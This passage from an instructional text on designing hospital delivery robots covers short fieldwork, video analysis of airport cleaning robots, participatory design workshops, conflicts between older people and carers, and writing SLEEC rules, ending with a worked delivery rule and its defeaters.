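*User experience design methodologies for developing a tele-round platform* describes a recent project on remote ward rounds in Brazil. One designer spent only five hours in each of two intensive care units, one in a public hospital and one in a private one. The designer observed and interviewed staff to learn about the number of beds, the make-up of the team, work schedules, how rounds were recorded and how checklists were used. Ten hours is enough to gather this information and see some differences between the two hospitals, but not to see a full day in either.

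A short study also needs a narrower question before it starts, as *Chances for learning intraprofessional collaboration between residents in hospitals* explains when describing its method. A narrower question saves time but fixes in advance what counts as relevant. A researcher who came to the Danish basement to ask how kitchen staff used the robots might never have spoken to a porter.

A checklist can broaden the question. The *Socio Technical Systems Engineering Handbook*, from LSCITS, a British research project on complex IT systems, describes one called Coherence for software engineers with no training in ethnography. It lists questions under three "social viewpoints". The table applies one question from each viewpoint to the invented nurses' station.

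| Social viewpoint | Sample question | What to watch for at the invented station |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed coordination | How clear are the boundaries between people's responsibilities? | Who accepts a delivery when the nurse who ordered it is with a patient |
| Plans and procedures | What happens when the formal procedure fails? | What staff do when a dose has not arrived by the time it is due |
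| Awareness of work | How does the layout help people interact with one another and with objects? | Whether a nurse on the telephone can see a delivery arrive |

Coherence adds four concerns that apply to all three viewpoints: how people use paper and computers, how far the work depends on skill and local knowledge, how the work is arranged in space and time, and how the organisation keeps knowledge of its procedures and its ways of coping with errors. At the station, an engineer considering the fourth concern would ask how the night staff know what to do when a drawer jams.

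LSCITS acknowledges that Coherence provides a framework but not a full process, and that the difference between viewpoints and concerns needs to be clearer in practice. A checklist also can't prompt anyone to look for something its writers didn't think of. The review *Ethnographic research as an evolving method for supporting healthcare improvement skills* reports that long fieldwork has declined as healthcare organisations demand rapid evidence, and that critics fear ethnography is being diluted. For *We can evaluate rapidly, but should we?*, Ellins, Daniel and Sidhu (2025) interviewed 15 researchers and funders in England about rapid healthcare evaluation, and "good enough" evidence was one of the main themes.

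For a delivery robot, short visits to two contrasting wards are probably a better start than a long stay on one, because TUG worked much better on some units than on others. The team can then return for longer to the places where the first visits found problems.

### Six hours of cleaning robots

Video analysis examines a very small amount of behaviour in great detail. Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of video of two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and the other hip-high, in three areas of the airport. They watched all of it and picked out 40 clips in which something went wrong, went unusually smoothly, or seemed especially typical or odd. They then transcribed 22 shorter clips, none longer than a minute, moment by moment and discussed them as a group. The closest analysis therefore covered at most 22 minutes, about 6% of the footage.

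The robots rarely hit anything. To find out what they lacked, Brown and colleagues organised the clips around three things that pedestrians work out about one another at a glance.

**Where people are going.** A couple and a mother with her child were crossing a hall towards a robot. The robot would probably have cleared their path in time if it had kept moving, but it stopped directly in front of them. Both pairs stopped too, waited a few seconds, and then started to walk round it, one pair to the left and the other to the right. The robot then moved again, into the path of the mother and child, and the mother had to pull the child almost into a run to get past.

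Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term from earlier work on self-driving cars that is unrelated to the halting problem in computer science. When a machine stops without showing why, people can't tell whether it is giving way or is stuck, so they don't know who should go next. Pedestrians usually avoid this by continuously adjusting to one another, so that when one steps aside, the other also changes course. The robot didn't adjust in this way. The robots in the Danish basement also confused people by stopping for safety, but the airport clip shows that restarting can be just as confusing.

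**Who is with whom.** A robot in a café headed for the gap between the first and second of three people in a queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled from side to side and stayed put even after the second person widened the gap. Finally it turned and went round the queue, and the third person had to step out of its way. The robot treated the gap as free floor, while everyone else saw it as part of the queue. People in a queue may be strangers, so software that recognises only friends or families walking together would miss them.

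Whether a cleaning robot gets in people's way depends partly on what they are using the place for, which can change within minutes. Outside a busy toilet, a robot cleaned back and forth about a metre from the doors while eight people waited or went in. It then drove towards the space between a couple and their bags, and they had to snatch the bags out of its path. It stopped in front of the door. At a closed airport gate, another robot cleaned without bothering anyone until a plane arrived and its passengers surrounded it. A supervisor had to drive it away by hand.

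A hospital has equivalents of all three. A porter with an empty wheelchair may be on the way to collect a patient, two nurses standing apart may be sharing a chart, and an empty patch of floor outside a treatment room may be needed for a bed that is about to come out. The questions are therefore useful prompts for an observer, although a robot may lack the capabilities to answer them.

A written note of the first incident might have recorded only that passengers walked round a robot. The video shows the order of the moves, which an engineer needs to know to change them. It can't show why the robot's software made it stop, or what happened out of shot. Analysing the video also takes a lot of expert time, since several researchers have to go over the same few seconds together. Brown and colleagues learned about the cleaners' experience by accompanying them and interviewing some of them. The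 cleaners said the robots saved time, but they also had to position and supervise the robots and take over when one got too close to people.

The importance of these incidents is debatable. The delays were short, people walked on, and the airport considered the robots a success. Brown and colleagues reply that small frustrations add up and will grow as robots become more common, but they did not measure this effect. Their argument is stronger for hospitals, where a stand-off of a few seconds is more serious if one party is pushing a patient's bed.

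Researchers can also use video to count interactions. Sabanovic, Michalowski and Simmons, in *Robots in the Wild* (2006), coded about 12.5 hours of footage of a robot receptionist at an American university. The robot's software classed 772 people as interacting with it, while the human observers counted 195. The software relied mainly on where people were standing, but in 32% of the cases where someone stood in front of the robot, they did not interact with it. A hospital that judges a robot by the robot's own logs could overcount interactions in the same way.

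### How fieldwork goes wrong, and when to stop

If a team hears mainly from managers, its notes will match the procedure manual and leave out workarounds. Kitchen managers in the Danish hospital told Tornbjerg Eriksen that the robots' names, Prop and Berta, created trust and made people treat them kindly, but workers in the same basement poured food into the robots. The managers may have been right about their own staff, but they were not describing the porters. LSCITS therefore advises engineers to check by observation whether people do what they say they do. Reddy and colleagues quote an example from medication work. Formally, a doctor orders a drug and a nurse gives it, but in practice nurses often suggest the dose, or give basic medication before the doctor has entered the request.

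Gaps in the hours observed are easier to detect, because a team can tally its observations by hour and weekday. Brown and colleagues filmed from early morning to the afternoon, although the cleaners preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. Their clips therefore show little of how the robots behave at those hours. A hospital team that observed only day shifts would also miss what happens at night.

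Staff may also perform for the observer. They might follow every procedure exactly, glance at the observer before acting or praise the robot to someone they associate with its owner. If they behave differently on the fifth day than on the first, the early notes deserve less weight. Randall and Rouncefield advise against taking early answers too seriously, because people reply according to what they know about the person asking. Patients and visitors react to observers as well. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that visible filming may have drawn extra attention to the robots.

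No fixed number of hours makes fieldwork complete. Randall and Rouncefield suggest stopping when the learning curve flattens and the fieldworker knows what they have not yet seen. The second condition matters because boredom is a poor guide to when to stop. In their account of a fieldworker's moods, "this is really boring" comes just before "I've not seen that before".

At the invented station, the notes might become repetitive after six shifts, before the observer has seen a resuscitation. Waiting for one could take weeks, so the team could instead ask staff to walk through what they would do. The team could then mark any requirement based on that account as unobserved, so that somebody tests it with particular care.

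### What a few cases can support

A study of two robots in one airport or of a single intensive care unit is a narrow basis for general rules about robots in public or about hospitals. LSCITS reports a common complaint that field studies are separate cases with little to connect them and no power to predict. Reddy and colleagues themselves cite a study in which two children's clinics with the same information needs received the same electronic record system, but only one adopted it. A researcher who had visited only the clinic that adopted it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

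Brown and colleagues answer that their findings rest on "analytic generalisability". For ethnographers, this means that a case shows how something happens, and readers can then check whether the same conditions exist elsewhere. The halting problem requires a machine that stops without showing why and people who need to know who goes next. Hospital corridors have both, so the problem could occur there regardless of how many passengers met the robot in the airport. Researchers have also found the problem with self-driving cars and other robots, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one machine. The LSCITS handbook team looked for such recurrences and collected ten patterns of cooperative work that appeared at more than one site.

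This is a good defence of using small studies to discover requirements. Randall and Rouncefield go further and tell fieldworkers that reliability, validity and generalisation are not that important, which is harder to accept when a hospital will build a system from the results. A team has to decide which problems to fix first, and clips that researchers chose because they were noteworthy can't show how often each problem occurs. To learn that, the team needs to count occurrences, as Sabanovic and colleagues did, or at least study a second site.

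The porter who held up the bag at the invented station is only one person on one ward, so it is worth watching for the gesture elsewhere and counting how many porters do something similar before engineers fit the robot with a light.

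## Interviewing and designing with staff, patients and visitors

Observers at the invented nurses' station can see the porter hold up the bag, but they have to ask him why. He may say that the nurse needs to read the label to judge how urgent the drug is. If so, a light on the robot would be a poor substitute, because it would show that something had arrived but not which drug it was.

Interviews and design sessions bring out reasons like this one, as well as fears and wishes that people have not acted on. They are less reliable when people judge a machine they have never worked with. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, showed short videos of four kinds of care robot to 298 people with healthcare experience in the United States, Mexico and Chile. On a seven-point scale, delivery robots got an average overall rating of 5.8 from the American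 group and 6.2 from the Mexican and Chilean group. The researchers' example of a delivery robot was TUG, the model that oncology staff kicked in Mutlu and Forlizzi's study. The robot may have improved since then, but people watching a video also don't experience problems such as the robot interrupting their telephone calls.

### What each method can reveal, and in what order

It makes sense to start with conversations and move on to physical prototypes, because a drawing is cheaper to change than a cabinet. Individual interviews should come before group sessions, so that a junior nurse can complain without her manager listening.

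| Order | Method | What it could reveal at the invented station | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual interviews | Why the porter raises the bag | People describe the official procedure or say what they think the interviewer wants |
| 2 | Focus group, a guided discussion among several people | Whether nurses and pharmacy staff agree on who unloads the robot | Senior or talkative people dominate |
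| 3 | Storyboard, a series of drawings of one delivery | A missing step, such as what happens if nobody comes | A drawn robot never gets stuck |
| 4 | Role play with a human-operated robot | Whether a busy nurse notices a silent robot | The operator understands more than the software will |
| 5 | Full-scale prototype on the ward | Whether a bed can get past and the drawer is at a usable height | A short trial doesn't show irritation building up |

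The team should then interview the same people again, since they can now judge something they have met.

*Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, by Fischer, Seibt and colleagues, describes a similar order in SMOOTH, a project to build a robot for a Danish care home. An observer spent 24 hours there recording how staff handled laundry, rubbish, meals and drinks. The team then held interviews, focus groups and workshops, and later brought mock-up robots to the home. One planned task was to offer residents water, because people may lose their sense of thirst as they age. But each day shift had two carers for five or six residents, and they already knew what each resident liked to drink and when, so a robot had less to add. If the team had only asked whether dehydration was a problem in old age, people would probably have said yes.

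Designers can learn a lot from a single group session if its subject is narrow. For *Exploring the Use of Social Robots to Prepare Children for Radiological Procedures* (2025), Nigro, Righini and Spitale spent 75 minutes with a radiologist, three radiographers and a clinical engineer at a children's hospital in Milan. The group discussed children's needs and current practice for the first half hour, before anyone introduced a robot. Staff explained that children are afraid mainly because they don't know what will happen, and that anxious parents pass on their fear. They said that seeing a younger child cope encourages some children but makes others feel worse. They also preferred to prepare one child at a time, because a group is distracting. An observer might have seen this without realising it was deliberate.

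The second half of the session is weaker evidence. Participants watched a robot make small talk with one of them for about ten minutes, then suggested that it could guide families, entertain them in the waiting room or help explain the scan. These suggestions were guesses about a machine they barely knew, and no child or parent was there to comment.

Role play can test such guesses early. In the "Wizard of Oz" technique, a hidden operator steers the robot and chooses its words while nurses act out a delivery. The team at the invented station could try silence, a light and a spoken message in one afternoon, before programming any of them. The operator should follow written rules and use only information that the robot's sensors could supply. Otherwise, the nurses will be judging the operator's own tact. The same person should run every trial, because operators differ in how cautious they are,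 as they did in the 2018 interruptibility experiment.

### Fourteen weeks from sketch to full-scale prototype

In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2026) took one group through most of these stages. They ran 14 weekly three-hour workshops with 22 participants, including programmers, artists, makers, health workers and two residents of a rehabilitation facility. Teams designed robots for an emergency department, a long-term rehabilitation facility and a sleep disorder clinic. The robots were meant to relieve staff of work such as paperwork, avoidable walking and repeated explanations.

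In the first week, participants questioned health workers from the three settings. In the second, they used 3D-printed miniature rooms to discuss space and workflow. They then drew storyboards showing 19 robot roles, built seven cardboard models and finally made three full-scale prototypes, one for each setting. Sessions on robotics, design and fabrication ran alongside this work.

Early suggestions included a "flying angel" and a robot on a ceiling track. A resident of the rehabilitation facility objected that a flying robot would be unbearably noisy. As the teams moved from drawings to cardboard models, they worried more about how the robots would look and feel. The emergency team began with a head on a base, which seemed too much like furniture, and rounded it into a bear. When the rehabilitation team built its robot at full scale, it found that the drawer was too small. The sleep clinic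 team reordered its robot's drawers so that a technician would not have to stoop, and noticed that the robot's tablet would need a power supply.

Building the robots took effort, so the teams had to choose what to include. The emergency team set aside a check-in assistant to concentrate on delivering supplies, which a doctor had said would be most useful. Its final robot dispensed medical kits. The sleep clinic's robot was a concierge with soft lights and storage, and the rehabilitation facility's robot offered entertainment and displayed residents' schedules.

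Working on three settings at once also showed that the same word could refer to different needs. All three teams considered a robot that guides people. In the emergency department, it would take patients quickly to the next room. In the sleep clinic, it would show newcomers around and explain what would happen. Rehabilitation residents already knew their building, so guiding mattered less there. A requirement such as "the robot guides patients" would therefore be too vague.

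Bai and colleagues drew eight guidelines from the workshops:

- Start from needs that call for a physical presence, rather than from the available technology.
- Map the real workflow and the space in which it happens.
- Build increasingly realistic prototypes, which expose problems of size, feel and fit.
- Use limits on money, time and engineering effort to decide what to build first.
- Explain technical ideas through demonstrations and participants' own experience.
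- Add technical detail gradually, as the prototypes and participants' understanding develop.
- Combine the perspectives of artists, health workers, carers, engineers and patients.
- Ask participants about their skills and experience as well as their needs.

The advice on realistic prototypes has the clearest support, because nobody had noticed the drawer problems on paper or in cardboard. The advice to start from needs is sensible, but the workshops did not entirely follow it. Participants saw a demonstration of a commercial mobile base in the first week and designed their robots to sit on top of it. This gave them little reason to consider solutions other than a robot, such as another technician or a better leaflet for the sleep clinic. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether 14 weeks worked better than four would have.

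Bai and colleagues credit the process with "more deployable solutions", but the prototypes went to a public showcase rather than a ward. Only five health workers from the three target settings took part consistently. Participants were unpaid, so those who volunteered may have been people who already liked robots, and their long relationships with the researchers may have discouraged criticism. The emergency team considered patients who walk in but not those who arrive by ambulance.

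The participant list also includes nobody identified as a nurse, porter, cleaner or sleep technician. A technician might have disagreed with the sleep clinic's chief, who judged that the new drawer order would suit the technician, and with a participant listed as a programmer, who described technicians' work as "very robotic".

### Asking patients whether they are comfortable with a robot

Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence*, interviewed nine of the participants for about 30 minutes each after the workshops. Each person rated how promising healthcare robots had seemed before the workshops and how promising they seemed now. Five rated them higher now, three the same and one lower. The person who gave the lower rating had arrived "imagining robots doing everything" and had since learned about constraints such as cost. Lower enthusiasm may be a good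 outcome if it brings expectations closer to what the robots can do. But people rated their earlier views from memory, so the ratings give only a rough idea of how opinions changed.

When they pictured robots in hospitals, seven of the nine thought a robot would affect how people saw the hospital. One expected people to take it as a sign that the hospital checks things more than once. That could be a problem if the robot only carries boxes, because patients might trust it to catch a medication error.

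Five participants wanted staff to introduce the robot and explain what it was for. Four thought hospitals should not impose robots on every patient. One suggested asking patients, "are you comfortable with robots—yes or no?", and not using robots with anyone who said no. Another wanted alternatives for people who needed more time to get used to robots. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the design before deployment, offering test runs, letting people decide when and how to interact, and keeping the robot to a defined role under human oversight.

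At the invented hospital, a patient could keep the robot out of her room but could not avoid it in the corridor. Staff should therefore ask about a particular encounter, such as whether the robot may come to the bedside or a nurse should collect the drug at the door. They should ask again after the patient has seen the robot, because she could only imagine it when she first answered. The hospital also has to make refusal practical, because a patient who refuses the robot may have to wait if nobody is free to fetch the drug.

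Only one of the nine people interviewed was a patient. All nine had spent months designing robots, and the interviews did not follow the use of a robot on a ward. Their suggestions are worth trying, but neither study shows that they work.

### When older people and their carers disagree

Bai and colleagues also saw disagreement during the workshops, where the sleep clinic team argued about how a drawer should open and how its door should work at night. Testing a prototype may resolve an argument like that, but it can't determine whether a robot should obey an older person or the relatives who worry about them.

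Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, studied such conflicts for ACCOMPANY, a European project developing a robot for older people who live alone. The project held 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Some groups consisted of older people, some of informal carers such as relatives, and some of paid carers. They discussed four invented cases:

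- Marie has leg ulcers and ignores the robot's suggestions to walk, then tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank's daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to make new friends.
- Nina has become rude since a stroke, so her robot withholds help until she says please.
- Louis falls about once a week. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them each time and to block his online poker, and he refuses both.

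Draper and Sorell had already argued that autonomy, the capacity to make choices and live by them, should take priority when it conflicts with other values. Participants mostly agreed, except where someone risked serious harm. In every group, the prevailing view was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if Louis objected. The most common compromise was to give him time to get up first. He could choose how long, within narrow limits, and perhaps whom the robot called, but he could not turn the alert off. Participants disagreed on how long the delay should be.

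Older people, informal carers and paid carers differed in how far they would give way. Older people tended to think the person's wishes should prevail if a compromise failed. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers conceded least, partly because they had to divide their time fairly among clients. One paid carer would have told Louis that they could not support him at home without the alerts.

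Some participants approached a dispute by asking what a person in the robot's role would do. A servant would follow orders, but one participant compared the poker to a nurse suggesting a game. The same reasoning could help at the invented station. If staff see the robot as a porter, it should hand over the tablets and leave without reminding the patient to take them.

Carers expected older people to have difficulty accepting a robot, but the older people did not question its presence, though they disliked some of the things it did. A team that had consulted only carers might have focused on making the robot look friendlier and not stopped it from nagging Marie.

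Draper and Sorell acknowledge that writing the cases to provoke particular conflicts almost certainly biased the results. Each case was also set in one person's home, whereas a ward robot has to serve many people at once.

The newer comparison by Londoño and colleagues found that health workers can agree on a value and mean different things by it. Participants in the United States who raised fairness tended to worry about biased data, while those in Mexico and Chile worried about who could afford the robots. The Mexican and Chilean group also had more favourable attitudes to the robots but less intention to use them. Their intention scores averaged between 3.5 and 3.8 out of seven, compared with 4.3 to 4.9 in the American group. A survey of attitudes alone would have missed this lower intention, which the researchers suggest may be explained by cost.

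Differences between the four kinds of robot were small, but participants thought a robot for helping patients into bed would be less useful than one for deliveries. Some welcomed it because it could prevent back injuries, while others feared it would drop someone. In all three countries, participants doubted that robots were suitable for psychiatric patients and children, who may not understand what the machine is.

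### Ways of settling a conflict

Suppose patients near the invented station want the robot to be silent at night, but the only nurse on duty is often in another room and wants it to announce every delivery. Before anyone proposes a solution, the team should work out what each side stands to lose. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) offers a list of values that can help, based on 43 publications and reviewed by experts in the ethics of technology. It includes the privacy of bystanders who have not consented, which nurses and patients might forget while arguing about noise. The review excluded transport robots, and the people affected by robots did not check the list, so the team should use it only to prompt discussion.

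It is usually best to start with negotiation because it may remove the conflict. Here, the robot could send a message to a device in the nurse's pocket. But negotiation favours whoever can walk away. Louis's carers could threaten to withdraw their support, but a cleaner negotiating with the head of pharmacy has little to bargain with.

Ranking the values gives quicker and more consistent answers. If safety always comes before quiet, the robot speaks. But a strict ranking ignores how much safety is at stake, so the robot would also wake six patients for a packet of vitamins. The ACCOMPANY participants avoided this problem by making Louis's autonomy depend on the severity of the harm. The hospital could likewise allow the robot to make a sound at night only for drugs the pharmacy has marked urgent.

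With a default and individual choice, the robot behaves in a standard way unless someone asks for something different. This works when the choice mainly affects the person making it. Marie could decide when the robot suggests a walk, so that it doesn't interrupt her favourite programme. In a shared bay, though, a spoken reminder for one patient can wake another, so the ward would have to choose for everyone.

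An accountable body will have to settle the conflicts that remain. It could be a named manager or a committee that includes night nurses and patient representatives. One of Londoño and colleagues' respondents asked who would take the blame if a robot brought the wrong drugs to the wrong room. A body that is answerable for such mistakes has a reason to be careful, but it may know little about working nights. It should record who objected, why it overruled them and when it will review the decision.

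In a hospital, the accountable body should probably set limits, such as how soon a nurse must learn of an urgent drug, and let each ward negotiate within them. Software can later find contradictions in the written requirements, but someone still has to decide whether the patients' sleep or the nurse's convenience takes priority.

### Reaching the people who are missing

Weekly unpaid workshops suit people with free time. In the SMOOTH care home, one carer covered the night shift for five or six residents and could hardly have left to attend one. A team can instead interview night staff for ten minutes between rounds and pin up a storyboard in the staff room.

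Contract cleaners often work for a different employer, so the team may need that employer's agreement to interview them in paid hours. Some will need an interpreter. They also need to be assured that their supervisor won't learn who said what. Some of the paid carers in the ACCOMPANY groups feared that a robot could monitor their work, and a cleaner on a temporary contract may have the same fear but not want to admit it in front of a manager.

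Visitors rarely come to workshops, but some will talk for two minutes in a corridor. These conversations work best next to a full-scale mock-up. Visitors notice things staff no longer see. One artist in Bai and colleagues' workshops had spent many hours in emergency rooms with a chronically ill partner, and described how the aisles narrow when trolleys line the walls. An engineer could use that to decide how much clear width the robot needs before it enters a corridor.

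Patients who cannot speak for themselves are harder to include. One of Londoño and colleagues' respondents suggested asking a relative to consent on behalf of a patient with dementia. A relative can describe the patient's habits and fears but may guess wrongly what the patient would think of a robot, as the ACCOMPANY carers seem to have done. The team could also watch how the patient responds to a prototype, with a familiar carer ready to stop the session, and treat agitation or turning away as an objection. If the patient's wishes remain unclear, the cautious requirement is to keep the robot out of the room.

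### When the decision comes first

Hospitals can also use consultation to legitimise a decision they have already made. SMOOTH is a borderline case. The project drafted three uses for its robot with its funder and representatives of the care home before the 24-hour observation began. Staff and residents could then change what the robot would do, and the team did revise its plans, but the project existed to build a robot. Starting with a plan is defensible because few funders will pay for a project without one, and people find it easier to criticise a concrete proposal.

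Fischer and colleagues discuss the principle that social robots may do only what people "should but cannot do". This principle would give participants more power. A team that applied it strictly would have to drop the drinks task wherever carers already did it well.

The people affected can also agree without having a real choice. Some ACCOMPANY participants thought anyone who had accepted a robot should put up with what it did. But another imagined older people signing for one "instead of going into a care home", and someone who fears that alternative may agree to almost any terms. Draper and Sorell propose a trial period and the option to stop cooperating, which would make the agreement fairer.

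Before the first interview, the hospital should tell participants what is still undecided, whether that is having a robot at all, which wards it will visit, or only how loudly it will speak. It should also tell them if it has already signed the contract. Afterwards, it can publish each objection with the change that followed or the reason for making none. If objections have changed the robot's colour and face but never its route or the wards it visits, the participants probably had little influence.

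## Turning field findings into written requirements

The note about the raised bag at the invented nurses' station describes one porter and one nurse at 10:42 one morning, but a specification has to cover every arrival, including those nobody watched. To turn the note into a general rule, the team must decide which details matter, and it is easy to keep the wrong ones. For example, the porter stopped two metres away, but he may have done so out of politeness or because a linen trolley was in his way.

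### What a list of design implications leaves out

Papers reporting fieldwork to technology designers used to end, almost by custom, with a list of "implications for design". Dourish (2006), in *Implications for Design*, argued that judging fieldwork by such lists misses much of its value. Ethnographers interpret what they see, but the custom treats them only as collectors of facts for designers to convert into features. A good study explains why people act as they do, and readers can apply that explanation to situations the study never covered. Dourish contrasted fieldwork that offers "moments" (accounts of what happened) with fieldwork that offers models for understanding a setting.

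At the invented station, the moment is a porter holding up a bag. A designer who knew only this might give the robot a screen. A model of the moment would be that a delivery to a busy nurse is a short negotiation. The porter shows what he has brought, and the nurse decides, without ending her call, how soon to deal with it. A designer who knew this would see that the robot also needs a way to receive the nurse's answer.

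Dourish also questioned the assumption that only designers design a technology. People adapt technology to their own needs, and he saw this as a normal part of using it, not a sign of poor design. The Danish laboratory worker adapted the robot by shouting to ask whether colleagues had samples before sending it off. A specification that made the robot leave as soon as someone loaded it would have prevented this.

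He was criticising the way researchers judge academic papers, not design recommendations themselves, and he pointed out that the best outcome of a study may be advice on what not to build. A hospital project needs the list because engineers need statements to build from and testers need statements that the robot can fail. But it can keep the explanation next to each requirement, so that people can tell when the requirement no longer serves its purpose.

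### Patterns that keep the example

One practical way to turn field findings into requirements is to write them up as patterns. In *Informing the Requirements Process with Patterns of Cooperative Interaction*, Sommerville, Martin and Rouncefield (2003) compared field studies of control rooms, offices and banks and described ten recurring arrangements this way. Each pattern has a short general description with links to the workplaces where researchers saw it. The patterns don't prescribe a solution, because an arrangement that works in one place may fail in another.

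The pattern most relevant to the nurses' station is "working with interruptions", which draws on three workplaces. At a hotel training centre, receptionists had to fit a lot of paperwork around guests and telephone calls. Staff at a bank's software help desk had to record each call as well as answer it. In a council planning department, interruptions from colleagues were often welcome because staff could negotiate them and learn from them, but interruptions from outside were unpredictable and often reached the wrong person.

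Sommerville and colleagues show how an engineer might use the pattern for a student information system at a university. The pattern prompts questions, such as how users can pick up where they left off and how they find the best person to deal with an interruption. The answers are a starting point for talking to staff. The users worked in separate rooms and could not look round for a colleague, which led to requirements that the system show who else is using it and let a user send a question to all of them.

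The findings from the council offices suggest asking whether the nurse at the invented station can negotiate. The nurse on the telephone did this by pointing to the counter. A robot that only makes announcements is more like an outside caller, so the team might require it to let a nurse reply "later".

The researchers acknowledge that a sensitive analyst could have found the university requirements without the patterns. They also say that people who discover a pattern are too close to it to judge its usefulness, and they invited others to try the collection. The patterns are therefore best used as a source of questions, especially on a ward, which is unlike the offices they came from.

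### From principles to rules

Patterns help a team notice what matters, but they don't produce wording precise enough to build from. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms into precise requirements, called SLEEC rules. Its example is a robot that helps a person at home to get dressed.

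The original method starts with principles. A later version by several of the same researchers, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, starts with the system's capabilities. In that order, the steps are:

1. **List the capabilities.** Engineers explain what the robot can sense and do. The dressing robot can recognise speech, estimate a person's pose, call a support team and open or close the curtains.
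2. **Name the principles.** These come from laws, professional codes, ethical theory, cultural sources and the people affected. For dressing, they include autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
3. **Find a proxy for each principle.** A proxy is something the robot can act on that stands in for the principle. Agreeing to be dressed, for instance, is a proxy for autonomy.
4. **Map each proxy to a capability.** The robot can detect agreement through speech recognition and protect visual privacy by closing the curtains. If a necessary capability is missing, the engineers have to add it or the team has to drop the rule.
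5. **Write a preliminary rule.** One example is that when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
6. **Look for defeaters.** A defeater is an "unless" clause that changes or cancels the rule in stated circumstances. After adding one, the team checks whether the longer rule raises a new concern.

The curtain rule respects the user's autonomy, but it could expose someone who is undressed. Townsend and colleagues therefore added a defeater. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. This refusal could upset the user, so they added a second defeater that has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. They recorded how each clause affects the principles. The first defeater helps privacy and harms autonomy, and the second does the reverse.

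This makes the trade-off visible, but the final rule isn't obviously right. A human carer would probably offer a distressed person a dressing gown before exposing them to the street. The rule's only options are opening the curtains or keeping them closed, and a team that adds exceptions one at a time can easily miss a better response. Townsend and colleagues suggest one further exception, for when the lights are off at night and nobody can see in.

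They advise stopping when further refinement would add nothing relevant or would no longer increase confidence in the rule. That leaves a lot to judgement, and Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria as still to be developed. Townsend and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and the dressing robot was still under development. The example therefore shows that people can write such rules, but it doesn't show that users benefit from them.

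The method relies on consultation and includes no step for watching carers at work. Parnell, Merriman and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient strategies for socially compliant autonomous assistive dressing robots*, narrow this gap with techniques from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures. They combine these with a rule language to find requirements that depend on the environment and the situation. One technique, the Strategy Analysis Diagram, sets out different ways of doing a task and the circumstances that favour each. For the invented delivery, it might show that a porter can speak, hold up the bag, find another nurse or wait. The circumstances in which he chooses each one could become the conditions in a rule. Parnell and colleagues describe their approach as not specific to any field, but they applied it to a single critical event in dressing.

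### How to read a rule

A SLEEC rule has the basic form "when trigger then response". It can also include a condition on the trigger, a time limit and any number of defeaters. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents the research behind a formal version of the language. Software can check rules written in this version for contradictions.

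The language distinguishes events from measures. An event, such as a delivery arriving, happens at an instant, and its name starts with a capital letter. A measure is a value the system can look up immediately, and its name starts with a lowercase letter. According to *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a measure can be true or false, a number, or a position on a scale.

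Calinescu and colleagues give this rule for a home-care robot: "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". If the user is busy at mealtime, the robot puts off its reminder.

When a rule has several defeaters ("unless" clauses), the robot follows the last one whose condition holds, because each defeater applies to everything before it. If that defeater has no response attached, the rule doesn't apply, and the robot may do anything the other rules allow.

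The rule "The robot announces itself unless staff are occupied" still allows announcements when staff are occupied, although in everyday English it sounds like a ban. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. If Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome, she might still join remotely from Rome. A team that wants the robot to stay silent when staff are occupied has to write silence as the response in that case.

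### The delivery rule

Suppose observers at the invented station recorded 31 deliveries by porters. In 12 of them, the receiving nurse was free and the porter said what he had brought. In the other 19, the nurse was on the telephone or talking to a colleague. The porter silently held up the bag in 16 of those cases and spoke in three. In each case where he spoke, the bag had an urgent sticker from the pharmacy.

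The 12 ordinary cases suggest the basic rule, and the 16 silent ones suggest an exception. The stickers in the remaining three suggest an exception to that exception, though these cases could also look like bad manners. The team should check other explanations, for instance that the same impatient porter carried all three bags. Interviews with the porters can help.

Two principles are at stake: respect for the nurse's work and avoiding harm to the patient. The proxy for the first is whether staff are occupied, and for the second whether the pharmacy has marked the item urgent. The robot has a loudspeaker and can send messages to the nurse's device. The team writes:

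```
when DeliveryArrived then AnnounceAloud within 1 minute
  unless staffOccupied then SendMessage
  unless itemUrgent then AnnounceAloud
```

The two conditions can combine in four ways.

| Are staff occupied? | Is the item urgent? | Deciding clause | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Basic rule | Announces the delivery aloud within a minute |
| Yes | No | First "unless" | Sends a message |
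| Yes | Yes | Second "unless" | Announces the delivery aloud |
| No | Yes | Second "unless" | Announces the delivery aloud |

The actions match what the porters did, but the timing is wrong. Each defeater needs its own time limit, because the one-minute limit applies only to the basic rule. As written, the robot must announce vitamins within a minute but can announce an urgent antibiotic at any time.

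The last row also depends on how one reads the chain of defeaters. In the version that Troquard and colleagues translate into logic, a later defeater counts only if all the earlier ones hold. If staff are free, the robot therefore doesn't consider urgency, and the basic rule applies with its one-minute limit. Under the other reading, the robot still makes an announcement but has no deadline. Adding "within 1 minute" to both defeaters removes the difference.

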